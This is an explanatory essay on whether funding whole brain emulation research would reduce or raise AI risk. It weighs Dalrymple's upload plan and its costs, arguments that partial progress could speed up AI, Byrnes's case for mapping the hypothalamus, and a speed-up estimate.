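Funding emulation research could also affect when AI arrives and what kind it is. Since about 2010, some people who worry about AI have wanted to speed up emulation because they would trust copied humans more than machines designed from scratch. Others think this would backfire, since the research would show AI companies how brains learn long before it produced an emulation.

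### Why anyone would want emulations first

Aligning an AI means getting it to pursue what its makers intend, and nobody knows how to do this reliably for a system far more intelligent than people. A 2010 post on the forum LessWrong proposed emulation as a hedge in case alignment turns out to be too hard, because it would be another way of making powerful minds, one that starts with human values.

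In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (2011), Salamon reported that the vast majority of participants at a 2009 workshop thought emulation would make the arrival of AGI safer. Psychologists know a good deal about people, so a project could choose carefully whom to copy and give the copies good incentives. Fast copies could also monitor later, less humanlike AI. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon did not expect a world of emulations to be stable, but thought it might be a good place from which to build safe AI.

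Some advocates add that emulations would reduce the demand for AI. A company that can already rent fast, copyable workers gains less by building AI, so it may invest less in it. By the time AI arrived, police would have had practice with digital criminals who copy themselves onto other people's computers, and emulated people afraid of being kidnapped would want every large server inspected.

However, a world full of emulations would be much richer and have many more computers. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects the economy to double every month or so. Even in his more cautious growth model, where it doubles every 18 months, it would quadruple in three years. If AI's share of spending halved in that time, spending on AI would still double.

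Interest in emulation revived when forecasters began to expect AGI sooner. Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) asked whether researchers could speed up emulation enough to have human-derived software ready before unaligned AI arrives. If AGI is coming sooner, a safeguard is more urgent, but emulation is also less likely to be ready in time.

### Davidad's plan

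The computer scientist David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, proposed the most detailed crash programme. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) lists him alongside Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg. He said the plan might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. It would copy safety researchers and run the copies faster, rather than make the researchers themselves more productive.

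In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), Dalrymple discussed the plan with Sandberg, the researcher Lisa Thiergart and a host. He first argued that a scan has to record the synapses and the cell membranes but can leave out other details, such as the chemical marks on a neuron's DNA. People react within a fraction of a second, he reasoned, and in that time chemicals can drift no further than across a synapse. The rest of the signalling must therefore be electrical, and in brain tissue voltages exist only across cell membranes.

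The shape of a membrane isn't enough, however, because proteins embedded in it turn chemical signals into electrical ones and determine how strong those are and how long they last. Dalrymple guessed that dozens of kinds of protein matter. Technicians would have to give each kind its own fluorescent label, either by washing out one set of labels before adding the next, or by joining several dyes into a single molecule that works like a coloured barcode. He gave these proteins about a 70 per cent chance of being an obstacle, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, about 30 per cent.

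To test the method, his teams would grow organoids, small clumps of human neurons thin enough to watch live under a microscope. They would record an organoid's activity, then slice and scan it, and train a program to predict the recorded activity from the scan. This is a sensible way to find mistakes cheaply. But an organoid has no behavior, so predicting its activity well can't show that a copy would remember or behave correctly.

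Most of the money would go on scanning. Dalrymple worked out this cost during the conversation, for two kinds of machine and a ten-year deadline. The tissue takes up about 1.9 cubic metres after swelling to 11 times its original width.

| | Light microscopes | X-rays from particle accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-years needed | 6 million | 3,000 |
| Machines needed | 600,000 | 300 |
| Price of each | $200,000 | $10 million |
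| Total | $120 billion | $3 billion |

The X-ray figure assumes that engineers make the scanning ten times faster, and even then his own inputs give about 3,600 machine-years, not 3,000. X-ray imaging can distinguish only a few labels, so this approach works only if the size and shape of a synapse reveal which proteins it contains. Researchers would have to label a lot of tissue to find out whether they do. Microscopes have since improved, and the best method demonstrated so far would need about 900,000 machine-years instead of six million, which would still require a very large factory.

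The host estimated that the whole project would take 15 years and about 500 billion dollars. Asked how he would spend the first billion, Dalrymple listed ten smaller projects, including both kinds of labelling, a dedicated X-ray facility and finishing the upload of *C. elegans*. Sandberg worried more about what would happen when a simulation didn't match the tissue than about any single technology. The fault could be in the program, the scan or the recording, or in some feature of brains that nobody had thought to measure. The team might then spend years adjusting parameters until a bad model fit the data very well.

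### Safety researchers who cannot learn

Dalrymple's argument about reaction times applies only to quick thinking. Safety research takes months, and synapses change over that time. He accepted this in the comments, writing that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories.

The host asked whether such an upload might still be useful. Suppose somebody copied a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad just as she walked into the exam. Even with fixed synapses, the copy might solve the problems, which GPT-4, then the best language model, could not, because the medallist did most of her learning in the years before. Another commenter replied that a copy of the physicist Edward Witten that couldn't learn would know far more string theory than GPT-4 but couldn't write his groundbreaking papers, because that requires building new ideas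 on other new ideas.

The second example is now more convincing than the first, because AI systems no longer need an emulated medallist's help with hard mathematics, as the Navier–Stokes result showed. A short-lived expert might still be valuable if people could divide alignment into thousands of small questions, each answerable in one sitting, but Dalrymple was very unsure that they could.

Speed might not be enough even for uploads that can learn. One commenter guessed that a community of ordinary alignment researchers, given a hundred years, would settle on a plausible-sounding answer that was wrong and got everyone killed. This is the problem of a weak check again, with much higher stakes. Uploads running at most about five times faster than people would also need at least about twenty years to do a hundred years of research.

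Dalrymple no longer recommends the plan as a way to avert disaster. He wrote that uploading wouldn't save the world even if researchers could simulate every mechanism of plasticity, and that this was partly why he had stopped pursuing it.

### Wanting emulations first is not a reason to hurry them

In his reply to the 2010 LessWrong post, Shulman said that people at the Singularity Institute and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute tentatively agreed that it would be better for emulations to come before AI, but they were much less sure that speeding up emulation was the best use of additional money. The same scans and neuroscience might produce powerful AI before emulations. The theory needed for safe AI might also take longer to develop than rules for governing emulations, in which case that theory should get the money now.

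He also asked how much warning each technology would give. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of part of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, reports Bostrom's view that this depends on the order in which scanning, modelling and hardware mature. If hardware comes last, everybody can watch the price of an emulation fall for years. If the rules for modelling synapses come last, when computers are already cheap, thousands of copies could follow the first within weeks. A commenter compared emulation to stealing technology by picking the lock on a store of advanced machines, where the thief has nothing until the lock opens and then has everything.

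Participants in a two-day workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit tried to settle the question with numerical estimates. They estimated an 85 per cent chance that brain-inspired AI would arrive before any emulation, and found that speeding up emulation research would be very slightly worse than not doing so. Because the difference was so small, they used timing as a tiebreaker. According to *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, a LessWrong discussion that quotes the workshop's report, they reasoned that speeding up emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare.

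This verdict was very weak, and by the report's own account, its method of collecting opinions had many shortcomings. One reader of the report also saw no reason to expect brain-inspired AI to come first. He argued that knowing how a neuron works is not much more help in building a mind than knowing how a transistor works. Another replied that the brain is a working example of how to connect neurons, and that some parts of it are simple enough to copy early.

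One objection in the same discussion was that emulated safety researchers might get thousands of years of thinking done, but emulated AI developers would too. If building any AI is easier than building a safe one, speeding up both groups doesn't obviously help safety. The best reply was that a group controlling the first emulations would already have a great advantage over everyone else, and so would have little reason to rush into AI.

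Bostrom's *Superintelligence* adds that emulation would mean two dangerous transitions instead of one. People would first have to survive the arrival of emulations, and later the arrival of AI. This can still be the safer path if emulations make the second transition much less dangerous. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI built in the ordinary way carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe. If emulations come first, they carry a risk of 5 per cent and cut the later risk from AI to 15 per cent. The total is then

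1 − (0.95 × 0.85) = 19 per cent

which is a large improvement. But a push for emulation may produce brain-inspired AI instead. Eth, who compared the three routes in 2017 and favoured getting emulation before AI designed from scratch, cites Bostrom's view that brain-inspired AI is the least safe of them. It would be messier than a designed system and harder to align, and it wouldn't be a copy of anybody. Suppose its risk is 35 per cent. With the workshop's 85 per cent chance that it comes first, the push leads to an average risk of

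0.15 × 19 + 0.85 × 35 = 33 per cent

compared with 30 per cent for doing nothing. On these numbers, emulation would need about a one-in-three chance of winning the race before the push did any good. Bostrom himself said in 2014 that work on emulation would probably spill over into brain-inspired AI before it succeeded.

### The harm done by partial success

The recent post that calls emulation research net harmful turns this into a general argument. Its author thinks a true human emulation would be extremely valuable and worth the risk, but that researchers can't get there in one step. They will learn to emulate some cells before others, and fast electrical signals before slow chemical changes. Each partial success could be useful to an AI company, which only needs a part that works, even if it isn't faithful to any person. By this reasoning, solving anything between 5 and 95 per cent of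 the problem makes the world more dangerous, and most programmes that make progress will stop in that range.

Filling gaps in knowledge of the brain with machine learning makes the problem worse. If a team doesn't know how a type of neuron changes over a day, it can train a network until the whole model performs well. The result may be capable, but the trained part isn't human, and the larger that part is, the less reason there is to expect the model to have human values.

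The post rejects several ways to avoid this problem. A secret project might keep its discoveries from AI companies, but the work needs too many people for too many years to stay secret. A team could try to copy a brain without understanding any of it, but they would still have invented the tools for copying a piece of cortex. Leaving out learning would be safer, but the post compares the result, a person who lasts one minute, to a present-day chatbot.

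One commenter proposed emulating flies, then mice, then monkeys, arguing that an emulated mouse would not take over the world. The author worries that somebody could vastly enlarge the mouse's cortex and train it. The commenter also thought AI companies were improving their systems fast enough without help from neuroscience. On this view, either governments would stop the companies, in which case nobody could misuse the research, or the companies would build superintelligence anyway.

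The author had a good answer to the rescue plan, which assumes that a human brain can do something important that AI still can't. If so, emulation research will put that ability into a computer before it produces a whole person, and others can take it. If AI already has the ability, it is hard to see what the emulation would add. Halting AI development doesn't solve the problem either, since emulation research would keep producing the kind of knowledge the halt was supposed to prevent.

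This argument has a gap, because people might want an emulation for its trustworthiness, not its abilities. An emulated judge with no special talent could be useful if people trusted her and distrusted every AI, yet the parts of her brain would be worth little to an AI company. But living judges cost much less than 40,000 dollars an hour.

### Mapping the parts that make people kind

Steven Byrnes, who wrote the essay on how hard it is to find the brain's rules, agrees that a project to build human emulations would probably do harm. He still wants someone to fund connectomes because of a distinction he draws between two parts of the brain.

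He thinks the cortex runs one large and fairly uniform learning algorithm. Understanding that algorithm would help people build AGI, but a whole-brain map would add little to what tens of thousands of papers already report about it. Because a map is a snapshot, it doesn't show how an animal learns. It may record what the animal has learned, but language models already contain plenty of knowledge.

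The second part, which includes the hypothalamus, produces innate drives such as hunger, loneliness and, Byrnes hopes, compassion. It has a few thousand small groups of neurons with different jobs. Byrnes estimates that laboratories work out about ten of them a year, so 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A connectome would help researchers choose which groups to study first. Researchers could build an AI without this knowledge, but they might badly need it to make the AI care about people.

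The post's author wasn't persuaded. Safety researchers have often said that their work would speed up AI only a little and help alignment a lot, and the author thinks they have usually been wrong. The author compares such projects to used cars, because some may be good but a funder can't easily tell which. Byrnes replied that this is a reason to set a high standard, not to ignore the argument for a particular project.

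Byrnes has the better case, at least for a map limited to the regions he cares about. A whole-brain map would also include the cortex, and his claim that AI developers would learn little from it is a judgment about results nobody has seen yet. Funders could avoid much of the dispute by starting with the hypothalamus and brainstem of a mouse.

### One day sooner

The 2026 memo that estimated the value of a 100-million-dollar grant also estimated how much the grant would speed up AI. Let *N* be the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, *T* the number of years until AGI, and *S* the billions of dollars that the world spends each year on the relevant neuroscience. Neuroscience then contributes *N* × *T* years of progress, and the grant pays for 0.1/(*S* × *T*) of that neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives

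years gained = 0.1 × *N* / *S*

*T* cancels out. A longer wait gives neuroscience more time to contribute, but it also makes the grant a smaller part of the total.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| The grant as a share of a year's neuroscience | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| AI arrives sooner by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The first row is mostly judgment. The memo reviews the main advances in deep learning and counts those that owed something to the study of brains. A generous count gives 20 per cent over the field's whole history, about 5 per cent over the past 15 years and practically nothing in the past five. The 3 per cent is an average that allows for surprises, and the most likely value is zero, according to the memo. The 10 per cent comes from supposing a 20 per cent chance each decade of a discovery about the brain that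 saves AI researchers five years.

A day's speed-up, which the memo calls "essentially negligible", matters when compared with the benefit calculated for the same grant, a cut in existential risk of three in a million. The expected speed-up is 0.0021 years, and 0.000003 divided by 0.0021 is about 0.0014. So if getting AGI a year earlier would raise existential risk by more than 0.14 percentage points, the grant does more harm than good. Most people who worry enough about AI to consider such a grant probably think an extra year of preparation would cut the risk by more than that.

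The estimate may also be too low for this kind of research. It assumes that a dollar spent on emulation is only as likely to find the missing discovery as an average dollar of basic neuroscience, although emulation research aims directly at the rules by which brains learn. If it were ten times as likely, the 10 per cent and 7 per cent figures would give about 26 days.

### Whether AI still needs anything from the brain

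AI has advanced very fast since 2010 with hardly any help from neuroscience. This looks reassuring, because it suggests that AI developers don't need that help now. The net-harm post accepts this history but argues that AI has borrowed little from neuroscience because neuroscientists haven't yet found much worth borrowing, which an emulation project would aim to change.

Byrnes argues that language models are superb at applying existing knowledge but much worse at working something out over weeks and remembering it. People do this by changing their synapses, which is called plasticity. If that is the main thing AI still lacks, then plasticity is the most dangerous part of emulation research to solve. It is also the part funders would most want to solve, because an emulation can't do research without it, and finding its rules early is the most likely way for a grant to save more than a few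 days. The safe parts of the programme, such as better microscopes, do much less to bring a useful emulation closer.

But the danger may not depend on whether anyone funds emulation. The company Flourish has raised $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists says they want to discover the brain's "core algorithm". If Flourish or a rival succeeds, an emulation project will have little left to reveal. If AI companies work out for themselves how to make systems that keep learning, the worry mostly disappears, and so does much of the reason for wanting emulated researchers.

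### Baum's case for waiting

Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, responded to Hanson's *The Age of Em* in Scientific American with *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, which asked whether people should slow this research down. He worried more about the emulations themselves than about stolen algorithms. Emulations might take all the income that Hanson expects biological humans to live on. They might solve problems such as climate change sooner than people could, but if they lived in a few giant cities, as Hanson predicts, a few large bombs could kill nearly all of them. If they turned out not to be conscious, they could replace humanity with a busy world in which nobody felt anything.

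Baum found the balance of risks and benefits so unclear that he saw a case for delaying the underlying science until someone had worked it out. But he didn't recommend stopping. Neuroscience improves medicine, and better imaging helps people monitor pollution and find landmines. He thought these benefits probably outweigh the risks in the near term, but that some lines of research might need restricting later.

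He expected uploading to be several decades or even centuries away, leaving plenty of time to decide. If the net-harm argument is right, there is less time, because the rules of learning would be dangerous as soon as someone found them, perhaps decades before the first upload. A funder could act on Baum's advice now by paying for medical work and maps of the hypothalamus, and by requiring outside review before anyone publishes a general rule for how the cortex learns.
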